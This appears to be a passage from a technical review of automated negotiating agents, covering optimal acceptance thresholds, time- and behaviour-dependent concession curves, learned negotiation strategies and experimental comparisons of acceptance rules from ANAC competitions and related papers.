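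When dividing a pie, the program got an average of 86% with 10 rounds and 98% with 100, which matches the theory. In the tobacco negotiation, it scored about 0.79 with 10 rounds and 0.93 with 100. It beat every other program in both settings. The size of its lead is more informative than the win itself, because its thresholds are provably the best possible against such an opponent. Some competition programs, including the 2010 winner, Agent K, fell surprisingly far behind, especially with only 10 rounds.

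Baarslag and Hindriks next tested their program against opponents that concede on a fixed schedule, in six negotiations with between 3 and 188,160 possible deals. Against such opponents, a program needs to forecast the offers to come. They first gave their program perfect knowledge of those offers, and, as expected, it outperformed all the alternatives.

A more realistic test used a statistical method that fits a curve to the opponent's past offers and extends it to later rounds, with a margin of error. To reduce noise, the method used only the best offer from each stretch of time. This made the forecasts too optimistic, and the program held out for too much. For example, if an opponent's offers are scattered between 0.3 and 0.7, the best in each stretch will be near 0.7. A program that expects a last offer of 0.7 will refuse 0.65 with one offer to come, and then get 0.5 on average. Because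 each round's threshold is calculated from the next round's, one over-optimistic forecast for a late round can also raise the threshold in every earlier round.

As a crude remedy, they treated the top of the forecast, two standard deviations above its central estimate, as the most the opponent might offer, and assumed that anything between 0 and that figure was equally likely. With this deliberately gloomier forecast, the program did significantly better than every rival that lacked perfect knowledge. But the differences were small, partly because the opponents never went below 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 on their own utility scales, which left little to gain from good timing.

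A negotiator can also be cautious when setting the thresholds. *Optimal Stopping Theory for a Distributionally Robust Seller* (2022) describes a seller who wants the best result she can guarantee under the least favourable pattern of offers. She still works backwards from the last offer, but assumes the worst case at each step.

The simple Boulware tactic also did surprisingly well without any forecast. It keeps its demands high for most of the negotiation while its opponent concedes, then lowers them just in time to get a deal. The best thresholds against a conceding opponent follow much the same pattern, as in the example of the buyer whose bids rise. But Boulware sometimes refuses a good early offer that is never repeated.

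### Opponents who react

A real opponent is usually a single party with a plan, who may respond to a refusal by raising her offer or by leaving. A model in which offers arrive at random seems to leave out most of what happens in a negotiation.

Baarslag and Hindriks reply that an opponent's offers can look random even if her plan is not, because she doesn't know what the negotiator wants. Suppose an employer is bargaining with a candidate over salary, holidays and a start date. Many packages are worth the same to the employer, and she can't tell which the candidate likes best, so she proposes one after another. The offers go up and down in value for the candidate even while the employer steadily concedes. In the 2011 competition, only a quarter of moves gave the recipient a better offer than the previous one. Half of the programs made no explicit attempt to find deals that the other side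 would like.

This reply is convincing for negotiations over several issues, but much less so when a buyer and seller haggle over a price, since each knows which prices the other prefers. It also explains only why the offers vary, not how a refusal affects them. Baarslag and Hindriks acknowledge that an opponent's behaviour depends on whether one accepts and on what one proposes instead, but they leave that problem to later work. Their experiments don't address it, because none of the opponents reacted to anything.

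A seller who ignores how buyers react to refusals can lose money. Suppose that each time the house seller refuses a bid, there is a 10% risk that no more will come. Each threshold is then 0.9 × (1/2 + s²/2), where s is again the threshold with one fewer bid to come. With ten bids to come, the threshold falls from $293,055 to about $281,300, and with a thousand it would be hardly any higher. If refusals instead lead a buyer to bid more, the original thresholds are too low.

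The backwards calculation still works if the negotiator knows how the opponent reacts. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated buyer or seller with a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a more or less aggressive stance. Depending on the version, this opponent responds mainly to its own hidden situation or mainly to the negotiator's last move. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they can calculate the best policy against it, including the best counter-offers.

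Researchers use the best policy against a simulated opponent to work out why a negotiating program falls short. They run the program as usual, then give it the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, then the traits themselves. If it still does badly with full information, the problem is how it chooses what to do. However, the policy is best only against that simulation, and nobody has an equally complete description of a human buyer.

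### Learning when to accept

A program without such a description can try to learn the value of waiting from practice. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a neural network that takes the opponent's offer and the round number as input, then accepts or refuses the offer. It trained against opponents that conceded on a schedule over 20 rounds. Its reward was the value of the deal, or −1 if the talks broke off.

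The network soon learned that waiting brought better offers, so it waited longer and longer until it ran past the deadline and was penalized. It ended up accepting offers somewhat too early. Its timing was worst when the value of a deal changed little from one round to the next. Against an opponent that conceded at a nearly steady rate, it missed the best moment by almost 12 rounds on average, compared with 1 round against the one that conceded fastest.

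The penalty may be part of the reason. It would make no difference in the stopping model, because a negotiator who knows that an offer is the last one accepts it. But a network that is still learning acts partly at random and may reject the last offer. If the chance of rejection is 10% and the last offer averages 0.5, the expected value of waiting for it is only 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, so it makes sense to accept a lower offer earlier.

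*Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) describes a program that learns to combine simple acceptance tests and to switch between them over time. In one strategy it learned, an offer received between 40% and 95% of the way through the negotiation had to be at least as good as the program's own planned offer. It also had to rank high among the offers received so far, at first as good as the best of them and later in about the top 30%. In the last 5% of the time, the program dropped both tests and used only a threshold set by a neural network. A 2022 successor, *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, also uses deep learning to set the details of the acceptance tests.

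Learned policies depend heavily on the opponents they train against. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a program that learned both to make and to accept offers, and did well against simple opponents. When its designers added the programs from the 2022 ANAC competition to its training opponents, its results became much worse against every opponent, including those it had previously beaten. They suspect that it could not tell its opponents apart well.

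One of those competition programs, described in *ChargingBoul* (2025), follows the plain strict rule. It finished 0.001 behind the winner in 2022 and later scored about 0.96 against a learned negotiator of this kind, more than any other program tested. A good bidding strategy can evidently make up for a simple acceptance rule.

The 2025 competition included a version of the stopping problem in which a job hunter negotiates with several employers in turn and keeps the best deal he makes. His best deal so far becomes his reservation value for the next negotiation. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report a tie for first place across this and similar tasks. One winner, RUFL, estimated the chances of future deals with a search tree. The other, SAC Agent, had learned how fast to concede and acted as if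 there would be no further deals. It tied for first even though, according to Aydoğan and colleagues, ignoring future deals limits a program's performance.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) applied the same kind of training to four language models of different sizes. Each model acted as a seller with up to 12 rounds to agree on a contract, and in each turn it either accepted or made a counter-offer. Its reward was the utility of the deal, from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal, with small deductions for delay and badly formed messages. When all four models were trained with the same settings, the average score rose by 0.001 for the smallest and 0.078 for the largest. A higher learning rate produced larger gains at every size.

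Better acceptance decisions may explain only part of the improvement, because some trained sellers also opened with much more complete and ambitious proposals. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) gives a clearer example of a bad acceptance, in which an untrained model that valued hats and balls at 5 each and books at nothing settled for a single book after meeting some resistance. After training, models conceded more selectively.

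The freight tournament run by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues better isolates the effect of learned acceptance, because two of its programs, ML and ML2, made offers by the same learned method but decided whether to accept in different ways. ML used a formula for the value of continuing. The formula averaged the offer on the table with ML's own last offer, multiplied the result by the square root of the share of time left, and adjusted for ML's other negotiations. Before that adjustment, if the offer on the table is worth 0.5 to ML and its own last offer is worth 0.9, continuing is worth 0.49 at the halfway point and 0.35 with a quarter of the time left. ML2 instead used a classifier trained on examples of when to accept.

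As a carrier in a balanced market, ML2 earned an average of $98.50 above the reference price and ML earned $46.40, although ML2 found a customer less often (79% of the time, against 89%). When customers were scarce, the earnings gap shrank to about $5. As a customer in the balanced market, ML2 did slightly worse than ML. Learning when to accept helped mainly when a carrier was in a position to wait for a better offer.

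Another program in the tournament did poorly when waiting carried a risk that its training had left out. It had practised only in one-to-one negotiations, where no competitor could take the customer. It found a customer 62% of the time in the balanced market, but only 16% of the time when carriers had to compete for scarce customers. When carriers were scarce, it earned more than any of its eight rivals.

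## How negotiating agents schedule their concessions

To calculate the best offers or thresholds, a negotiator needs an estimate of how the opponent will behave. Most negotiating programs don't use one and instead lower their demands along a curve that a designer chose beforehand. Faratin and colleagues set out the standard curves in 1998, and researchers still build on them and test new programs against opponents that follow them.

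### Time-dependent tactics

A time-dependent tactic uses only the clock to set a program's target, the utility it aims for in its next offer. Baarslag writes the target as

u(t) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin) × (1 − F(t)), with F(t) = k + (1 − k) × t^(1/e)

Time t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. Pmax is the highest target the program can have, and Pmin is the lowest, which is often its reservation value. F(t) is the share of the distance from Pmax to Pmin that the program has conceded by time t. The constant k is the share the program concedes in its opening offer, so a program with k = 0 opens at Pmax, and one with k = 0.2 opens a fifth of the way down to Pmin.

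The exponent sets the shape of the curve. If e is below 1, the program makes most of its concessions near the end, which is called a Boulware tactic. If e is above 1, it makes most of them early, which is called a Conceder tactic. If e is 1, the target falls in a straight line. The table gives targets for Pmin = 0.4, Pmax = 1 and k = 0.

| Time elapsed | Boulware (e = 0.2) | Linear (e = 1) | Conceder (e = 2) |
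|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Halfway to the deadline, the Boulware agent has made 3% of its total concession, and the Conceder agent has made 71%. The Boulware agent makes 41% of its total concession in the last tenth of the time.

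Faratin and colleagues applied such a curve to each issue separately, so a program could hold firm on price while giving way on delivery. They also based concessions on scarce resources other than time. A customer talking to several suppliers, for example, is under less pressure to settle with any one of them and can concede more slowly.

### The strict rule on a concession curve

When a program combines one of these tactics with the strict rule, its acceptance threshold follows the same curve as its offers.

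Suppose the house seller has his fallback of $270,000, worth 0.4, and lowers his price along one of the three curves. The first buyer raises her bid steadily from $250,000 at the start to her limit of $280,000 at the deadline. If both use the strict rule and can make offers at any moment, they settle where his price meets her bid.

| Seller's tactic | Share of time used | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 94% | $278,200 |
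| Linear | 83% | $275,000 |
| Conceder | 78% | $273,500 |

The Boulware strategy earns him $4,700 more than the Conceder because it gives the buyer longer to raise her bid. But it relies on his having a turn very late in the talks. If he has only ten turns, at times 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, his last target is 0.65, or $282,300. The buyer has bid $277,000 by then. He refuses her bid, she can't pay his price, and they lose a deal that would have suited both. With twenty turns, his last target would be about $276,800 and they would agree.

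More turns won't help if Pmin corresponds to a higher price than the opponent can pay. If the seller sets Pmin at 0.7 because he hopes for at least $285,000, he will refuse $279,000 with one second left, even though it is $9,000 more than his fallback.

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, report a similar failure. They simulated a broker that hires carriers to move freight, starting at the bottom of a price range and raising its offer over ten rounds, using the strict rule. One type of carrier walked away unless the offer had risen 60% of the way up the range by round 8. The broker's target price started at the midpoint, so its offer could reach 60% only if a price update during the talks raised the target. Boulware and linear brokers made no deals with these carriers, and Conceders made a deal 10.8%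 of the time. Even a broker that went straight to the midpoint would have fallen short of 60%, though Nguyen and colleagues blame slow concession.

Setting Pmin to the reservation value removes this problem, but the seller's final price would then be $270,000, at which a sale earns him nothing beyond his fallback. If he thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $250,000 and $300,000, his best final price with this fallback is $285,000. The value of rejecting her bid is then 0.49, so he should accept anything above $274,500. A single curve cannot give both his best final price and the lowest bid he should accept.

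Faratin and colleagues tested their tactics in 200 randomly generated settings where a client and a supplier bargained over a price. They expected Boulwares to do best when there was plenty of time and Conceders when there was little. Conceders did overtake Boulwares under short deadlines, but linear tactics did best under both short and long ones. Boulwares got good deals but made significantly fewer of them. These Boulwares were extremely stubborn, and less rigid versions did better. The ranking also depends on the mix of opponents, as Faratin and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't establish that linear tactics are best in general.

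Their tests of the opening offer had a clearer result. When there was enough time and the client opened cautiously, suppliers who opened near the top of their range earned more than those who opened near the bottom.

### Tactics that copy the other side

A behaviour-dependent tactic bases a program's concessions on those of its opponent. The best known is tit-for-tat, of which Faratin and colleagues define three versions. Relative tit-for-tat copies the percentage by which the opponent recently changed its offer. Random absolute tit-for-tat copies the amount of the change and adds a small random adjustment. Averaged tit-for-tat uses the opponent's average percentage change over several rounds.

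If the buyer raises her bid by 2%, from $260,000 to $265,200, a seller who uses relative tit-for-tat multiplies his price by 260,000/265,200. This lowers it from $300,000 to about $294,100, so he gives up about $5,900 in return for her $5,200. Copying percentages favours the buyer because the seller's price is higher than hers. In the first runs of Faratin and colleagues' experiments, clients earned more than suppliers with every tactic, and the difference shrank when the researchers removed the imitative tactics.

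None of these formulas includes the deadline. Under relative tit-for-tat, if the buyer repeats her bid, the seller repeats his price. If two such negotiators stop conceding near the end, they will repeat their offers until time runs out, and under the strict rule their acceptance thresholds won't change either. The random adjustment in the absolute version may break the stalemate, but only by chance. A better solution, which Faratin and colleagues' model allows, is to combine imitation with a time-dependent tactic and give that tactic more weight as the deadline approaches.

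Nguyen and colleagues tried a more generous tit-for-tat. Whenever the carrier's last concession was less than 5% of the room the broker had left to concede, the broker had a 30% chance of conceding 15% of that room anyway. Over five such rounds, the chance of at least one of these concessions is 83%. This broker made a deal with 26.1% of the carriers that demanded 60% of the range, the highest rate of any formula compared. It did badly against carriers that made one large concession and then moved by only 2% a round. It copied their small steps and made a deal with 6.5% of them, compared with 50.8% for the Conceder.

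*Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) describes another program, Nice Tit-for-Tat, which waits near the deadline for an offer that it doesn't expect to improve in the time left, then accepts it.

MiCRO, introduced in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (de Jonge, 2022), is one of the simplest and most successful behaviour-dependent strategies. It ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and works down the list. It proposes a new deal only if its opponent has made at least as many different proposals as MiCRO has. Otherwise, it repeats a randomly chosen earlier proposal of its own. MiCRO has no model of its opponent and no parameters to tune, yet it beat the strongest programs from four past ANAC competitions. De Jonge concluded that the negotiations in those competitions were too simple to be a good test. MiCRO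 later came ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition and second of 15 in 2023.

MiCRO accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much to it as the least valuable deal it is currently willing to propose. This also avoids an odd consequence of the strict rule. Suppose MiCRO has proposed deals worth 1, 0.95 and 0.9 to itself and is about to repeat the first while it waits for the opponent to move. It would accept an offer worth 0.9, which it would have to refuse under the strict rule even though it has already proposed a deal worth that much.

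If its opponent stops making new proposals, MiCRO soon stops too, however close the deadline is. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, found that three copies of MiCRO can stall in this way even when one of them is willing to concede. Suppose A repeats an old proposal that is worth more to B than the new one B was about to make. B accepts and C refuses, but nobody has made a new proposal, so A and C keep waiting. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by counting an acceptance as a concession. The new version outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, though it will still keep waiting if an opponent refuses to concede.

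### Calculating the curve

A designer who picks e = 0.2 or e = 2 is guessing how the opponent will respond. Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, show how to calculate the sequence of offers instead. They assume that the negotiator can estimate the probability that the opponent will accept each possible deal, and that these probabilities are independent, so a refusal of one deal doesn't change the estimates for the others. The negotiator may also incur a loss that grows with the number of offers it plans. A deadline is the special case in which this loss is zero up to a limit and offers beyond the limit are impossible.

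Whatever the probabilities, the negotiator should make its chosen offers in order, from the most to the least valuable to itself. To see why, take two neighbouring offers worth u₁ and u₂, with u₂ the larger, and acceptance probabilities p₁ and p₂. Making the better offer first raises expected utility by

p₁ × p₂ × (u₂ − u₁)

The order matters only if the opponent would accept either deal, in which case the negotiator wants the better one to come first.

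Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues use a greedy algorithm to choose which offers to make, because trying every possible sequence would take far too long. The algorithm first picks the deal with the highest expected utility as a single offer. It then repeatedly adds the deal that most improves the whole plan, until it has used all the available offers or the next one would cost more than it adds. Finally, it sorts the chosen deals by utility. The researchers prove that this produces the best possible plan under their assumptions, provided each extra offer costs at least as much as the one before.

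For example, Bo is choosing between sushi (worth 0.9, with a 20% chance of agreement), Italian (0.5, 40%) and fast food (0.3, 90%). With no meal in the freezer, the algorithm first picks fast food, for an expected utility of 0.27. Adding sushi raises this to 0.396, whereas adding Italian would raise it only to 0.362, so if Bo can make two suggestions, Bo should suggest sushi and then fast food. A third suggestion, Italian, would go between them and raise the total to 0.47. If each suggestion took time and trouble equivalent to 0.1 of utility, the third wouldn't be worth making.

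When the algorithm is used to divide a pie, it produces nearly the same offers as the recursion for the house seller, and it likewise treats the chance that an offer will be accepted as independent of earlier refusals. This assumption is more plausible in a negotiation over many issues, where a refusal may reflect one unwelcome term. A program can revise its probabilities after each exchange and run the algorithm again.

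Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues tested the algorithm against an opponent that accepted each deal with a probability equal to the deal's value to the opponent. With 15 rounds and 1,600 possible deals, the algorithm averaged 0.95, while three past competition winners and a linear tactic averaged between 0.85 and 0.89. With only 27 possible deals, it scored 0.88 and one of the others matched it. Its lead was generally larger with shorter deadlines. The comparison favored the algorithm, as its designers point out, because only it knew the acceptance probabilities and used them optimally. The results therefore show how much a good plan helps a negotiator with accurate beliefs, but not how well the method would work with beliefs formed during the talks.

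Florijn and colleagues extend the method to a negotiator with a reservation value, which they treat as a final offer that always succeeds. They keep the acceptance probabilities fixed, and their algorithm, MIA-RVelous, still adds deals greedily. When Bo can fall back on the freezer meal worth 0.2, the algorithm changes the second of Bo's two suggestions from fast food to Italian, which raises the plan's value from 0.412 to 0.436.

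If Pmin were Bo's reservation value of 0.2, a time-dependent tactic would lower its target towards 0.2 and end by suggesting fast food. The better plan stops at 0.5, because a small gain over the fallback isn't worth the lost chance of a larger one. Florijn and colleagues state a theorem that their plans are optimal, but they report no tests against other programs, so the gain in practice is unknown.

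### Learning and adjusting the curve

A program can also learn a schedule from practice. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* describes one that starts without knowing its opponent's preferences and estimates them from how often each option appears in the opponent's offers. Its designers divide the negotiation into phases and provide several tactics for each. The program can follow a Boulware curve, adjust the opponent's last offer slightly, choose a random deal above a target value, or pick an efficient deal, one that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. Neural networks choose the tactics, the length of each phase and the target. They first learn to imitate existing programs, then improve through trial and error.

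In tournaments with programs it hadn't met in training, this program averaged 0.90 against entrants from the 2017 competition and 0.86 against those from 2018. The best of the other programs averaged 0.75 and 0.78. The size of the lead is uncertain because some of the figures are inconsistent. In the 2017 comparison, for example, the program reached a deal every time, so its average over all negotiations should equal its average over successful ones, but the first is given as 0.90 and the second as 0.93.

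The program's training rewards are also strange, because its acceptance network received −1 for agreeing to any deal worth more to the opponent than to the program. A deal worth 0.7 to the program and 0.8 to the opponent therefore counted as a failure, which could teach the network to refuse good offers.

In one negotiation, the program learned to use the strict rule from 35% of the way through until the deadline. The rule may do less harm in this program than in one that follows a fixed curve, because this program had also learned how to choose the offers that set its threshold.

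*ChargingBoul* describes a program that adjusts its schedule to the opponent's. It estimates how late the opponent concedes, then makes a sharp concession when the opponent should be close to its minimum. In its designers' example, this happens after 97% of the time has passed. Against a Boulware opponent, the program lowers its minimum from 0.5 to 0.3. It may then propose the best offer it has received, if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent.

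ChargingBoul makes no late concession to opponents that never concede. Its designers reason that failing to reach a deal hurts such an opponent more than it hurts ChargingBoul, because a hardliner can do well in a tournament only by exploiting programs that concede. This makes sense when the aim is to rank above the opponent, but it would be a poor reason for the house seller to lose a sale, since he gains nothing from the buyer's loss.

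Nguyen and colleagues adjust the curve to the market instead. They set the exponent e to 3 divided by the spread, the percentage gap between the broker's lowest price and its target price. At a spread of 1%, the exponent is 3, so the broker concedes quickly because it has little to gain by holding out. At 15%, the exponent is 0.2, and the broker holds firm.

If the target price changes during the talks, the formula could make the broker withdraw an offer. Suppose the broker's lowest price is $1,000, its target is $1,030 and it has offered $1,021 in round 7 of 10. If the target drops to $1,024, a broker that keeps to a straight line will offer $1,019 in round 8. Nguyen and colleagues' method finds the point on the new line that matches the last offer, rounds up to the next whole step and continues from there, so the broker offers $1,022 instead. If the new target were below $1,021, the broker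 would repeat its last offer.

They ran 21,000 simulated negotiations with each schedule. The last column of the table is the share of negotiations that ended in a deal multiplied by the average saving per deal, so a failed negotiation counts as zero saving.

| Broker's schedule | Deals | Share of price range saved per deal | Saved per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (e = 0.6) | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.477 |
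| Linear (e = 1) | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.473 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.462 |
| Conceder (e = 2) | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.460 |
| Adjusted to the spread | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.449 |

The adjusted schedule does worst on this measure. It changes its behaviour as intended, making deals 68.4% of the time at narrow spreads and 60.6% at wide ones, where it saves more per deal. But the fixed Boulware schedule saved more per negotiation at narrow, medium and wide spreads. A broker who cares most about finding a carrier would do better with the fixed Conceder schedule, which made more deals than the adjusted one even at narrow spreads.

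The adjusted schedule's clearest advantage is that it never withdrew an offer, whereas the fixed Conceder did so about once every four negotiations. Nguyen and colleagues argue that carriers see withdrawn offers as bad faith. However, most of their simulated carriers conceded on a set schedule, so the experiment can't show how many deals an agent would lose by withdrawing offers.

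## Acceptance rules that loosen near the deadline

A program that concedes slowly and uses the strict rule may end up with no deal. Its designer could make it concede sooner, but the opponent would then see its demands fall and might hold out for more. The designer could instead leave the offers unchanged and loosen the acceptance rule. The opponent can see the program's offers but not the least it would accept, so this concession stays hidden until the program accepts an offer.

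### Thresholds, clocks and a combination

The simplest alternative to the strict rule is a fixed threshold, written AC_const(α), where the program accepts any offer worth at least α. In the survey by Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, Agent Smith used a threshold of 0.9 and FSEGA used a threshold of 1, which only a perfect deal could meet, and both combined the threshold with other conditions. A high threshold is useful mainly for accepting an offer that is unexpectedly good or that the opponent made by mistake.

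Under the time rule, AC_time(T), a program accepts any offer once a share T of the time has passed. Agent Smith did this from 92% onwards. The rule makes sense if any deal is better than no deal, but the terms then depend on what the opponent happens to offer. NegMAS provides the rule as *ACTime*, though its default is still the strict rule, with an added check against the reservation value.

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker combined these ideas in a rule they call AC_combi(T, α):

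accept if the strict rule accepts, or if time ≥ T and utility of the offer ≥ α

Until T, the program follows the strict rule. After T, it also accepts any offer worth at least α, even if it was about to ask for more. It recalculates this floor at every turn from the opponent's past offers. With 2% of the time left, for example, it uses the offers from the previous 2% as a sample of what is still to come, and sets α to the value of either the best offer in that window or the average one. A third version instead uses the best offer the opponent has made so far in the negotiation.

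Suppose a negotiation lasts 100 seconds, T is 0.9, and the program's planned offers are all worth at least 0.8 to it. The opponent sends an offer every two seconds. At second 11 it offered a deal worth 0.74 to the program, its best so far, and it never repeats that offer. From second 83 to second 89, its offers are worth 0.66, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.54. The table shows the rest.

| Second | Offer | Window | Average in window | Best in window |
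|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.52 | 82–91 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 93 | 0.60 | 86–93 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 95 | 0.64 | 90–95 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 97 | 0.58 | 94–97 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 99 | 0.61 | 98–99 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Under the time rule, the program accepts 0.52 at second 91. If its floor is the window average, it refuses that offer and accepts 0.60 at second 93. If its floor is the window maximum, it waits until second 95 and gets 0.64. It gets nothing if it holds out for the best offer ever, 0.74, or if it follows the strict rule.

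Waiting helped here only because the offers happened to improve. If the offer at second 95 had been worth 0.50, the program using the window maximum would have ended up with 0.58.

The window includes the offer on the table and shrinks as time passes. By second 99 it contains only that offer, so the program accepts it whatever it is worth. This is why a program can use the window maximum, which seems demanding, and still almost always get a deal. But a program with a fallback needs an extra check, or it might accept less than its reservation value on its last turn.

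These floors are rough substitutes for the thresholds that a negotiator could calculate by working backwards. If ten more offers are to come, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, the best threshold is 0.86. With ten earlier offers of the same kind, the window maximum would be 0.91 on average, which is slightly too demanding, and the window average would be about 0.50, which is far too lenient. If the opponent is conceding, both floors lag behind because they come from older, worse offers. The advantage of using either floor is that the program doesn't have to estimate any probabilities.

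### Testing the rules

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker tested 102 versions of the acceptance rules. They combined each version with the bidding strategies of Agent K, Yushu and IAMhaggler, which had come first, second and fourth in the 2010 competition. They left out the third-place program because its designers had also built Agent K. Each of the three negotiated against all seven programs from the competition.

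The researchers tested each rule in four scenarios. In the smallest, a buyer and a seller negotiate over a laptop, with 27 possible deals, and neither knows that the other also prefers a small screen. In the second, a maker of bicycle parts and a bicycle builder have strongly opposed interests and 180 possible deals. The third is the tobacco negotiation, with 576 possible deals. In the fourth, two people with different tastes shop for groceries together, with 1,600 possible deals. The programs played both sides of every scenario 15 times, for a total of 3 × 7 × 8 × 15 = 2,520 negotiations per rule. Each negotiation lasted three minutes, so testing one rule took 126 hours.

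| Acceptance rule | Mean utility | Agreement rate | Utility per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.9 | 0.343 | 36% | 0.952 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.55 | 0.619 | 92% | 0.671 |
| Time rule, T = 0.95 | 0.648 | 100% | 0.648 |
| Strict rule | 0.683 | 81% | 0.843 |
| Strict rule with slack (α = 1.02, β = 0.04) | 0.737 | 89% | 0.830 |
| Combined, T = 0.99, best offer ever | 0.737 | 93% | 0.796 |
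| Combined, T = 0.98, window average | 0.754 | 100% | 0.757 |
| Combined, T = 0.98, window maximum | 0.762 | 100% | 0.764 |

A break-off was worth nothing in these tests, so apart from rounding

mean utility = agreement rate × utility per agreement

A program can raise its score by making more deals or better ones, but a looser acceptance rule usually gives it more deals at a lower average value. With a threshold of 0.9, the programs got excellent deals but failed to agree in almost two-thirds of negotiations. With the time rule, they always agreed, but often on poor terms. With the strict rule, they got good deals, worth 0.843 on average, but failed to agree in 19% of negotiations and got nothing from those.

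With the window maximum, they reached a deal in nearly all of those too. The average value of a deal fell to 0.764, but mean utility rose by 0.079. If the deals they would have made anyway kept the same value, the extra ones averaged about 0.42. A program whose planned bid is worth 0.8 to it would refuse such a deal under the strict rule, but refusing in the last few seconds usually means getting no deal.

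The programs did worse overall when they accepted only offers that matched the best one they had received so far. They made better deals than with the window maximum, but 7% of their negotiations ended without a deal. An opponent's offers go up and down in value, so its best offer may be one it made by chance and won't repeat.

### How much the clock adds

The combined rule with the window maximum scored about 12% more than the plain strict rule, but only about 3% more than the strict rule with slack.

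The slack was more generous than in most existing programs. With α at 1.02 and β at 0.04, a program that plans to ask for 0.8 accepts any offer worth at least 0.745, at any time. The slack alone raised mean utility by 0.054, over two thirds of the combined rule's gain. It raised the agreement rate by only eight points, compared with 19 for the combined rule, but the average deal was worth almost as much as before. A plausible reason is that slack adds deals where the offer is already nearly as good as the one the program planned to make. In the deals it misses, the offer falls further below the plan, and the program gains less by accepting.

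The comparison with the slackened rule is the fairer test of how much a program gains by using the clock, because both rules are looser than the strict rule but only the combined rule changes as the deadline approaches. The 3% advantage is small but unlikely to be chance. The window maximum did significantly better than the slackened rule at every value of T the researchers tried, from 0.95 to 0.99, and the exact value hardly mattered.

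The programs' original acceptance rules also averaged 0.737, even though Agent K's was quite sophisticated. It used the mean and variance of all the offers received to estimate the best one still to come. (The other figures for the original rules can't all be right, because an agreement rate of 89% and 0.774 per agreement would give a mean of only 0.69.)

The fixed threshold did worse than the theory of random offers might suggest, because the theory assumes that a negotiator knows how good the offers are likely to be. In the experiment, the best threshold was about 0.6 for the bicycle companies and between 0.7 and 0.8 for the shoppers. In the laptop negotiation, anything up to 0.8 worked equally well, because most offers were good enough to accept at once. The single threshold that did best on average, 0.55, was a poor compromise across these cases. The window rules avoid this problem by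 basing their minimum on the current negotiation.

### Limits of the experiment

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker did not let the opponents accept offers, so that differences in the results would depend only on the rule they were testing. Normally, a negotiator who refuses an offer can hope that the opponent will accept his counter-offer or make a better offer herself. The experiment removed the first possibility, which makes refusing look less valuable than it is and probably exaggerates the benefit of a looser rule. Some of the 19% of negotiations that broke off under the strict rule might have ended in a deal if the opponent could have accepted an offer.

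Waiting also did not reduce the value of a deal in any of the four scenarios, and under the time rule the programs did better the longer they waited, from 0.533 at T = 0.1 to 0.648 at T = 0.95. Discounting could reverse this. Suppose deals lose value at a steady rate and are worth half as much by the deadline. After discounting, a deal worth 0.764 reached after 98% of the time would be worth 0.39, while one worth 0.6 reached after 30% of the time would be worth 0.49. A rule that loosens only in the last 2% of the time would not help a program take the earlier deal.

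The test also left out reservation values above zero and very large scenarios that some of the 2010 programs couldn't handle. The opponents had also not been adapted to the new rules. An opponent designed to exploit the window could fill it with poor offers just before the deadline, but the designers of these programs had no reason to try that.

### A later test with opponents that could accept

In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020) tested the combined rule under more realistic conditions. They built a program with adjustable settings and started it with the rule that had done best in the earlier experiment, using T = 0.98 and the window maximum. They then used a general-purpose tuning tool to search for better settings. The tool tries some settings, predicts which others will do well and quickly drops those that do badly.

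The tool searched for settings using 20 opponents and 56 scenarios, with a one-minute deadline. It could adjust the slack in the strict rule, choose the window average or maximum, and set T anywhere from 0.9 to 1. The researchers ran the search six times, and in searches 4 to 6 they gave the tool information about these scenarios and opponents. They then tested the results on 16 new opponents and 28 new scenarios.

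| Settings | α | β | T | Floor after T | Mean utility in new negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | Window maximum | 0.763 |
| Search 1 | 1.001 | 0.048 | 0.901 | Window average | 0.779 |
| Search 2 | 1.041 | 0.001 | 0.904 | Window average | 0.760 |
| Search 3 | 1.009 | 0.026 | 0.910 | Window maximum | 0.774 |
| Search 4 | 1.032 | 0.022 | 0.931 | Window average | 0.792 |
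| Search 5 | 1.015 | 0.017 | 0.925 | Window average | 0.795 |
| Search 6 | 1.027 | 0.022 | 0.943 | Window average | 0.789 |

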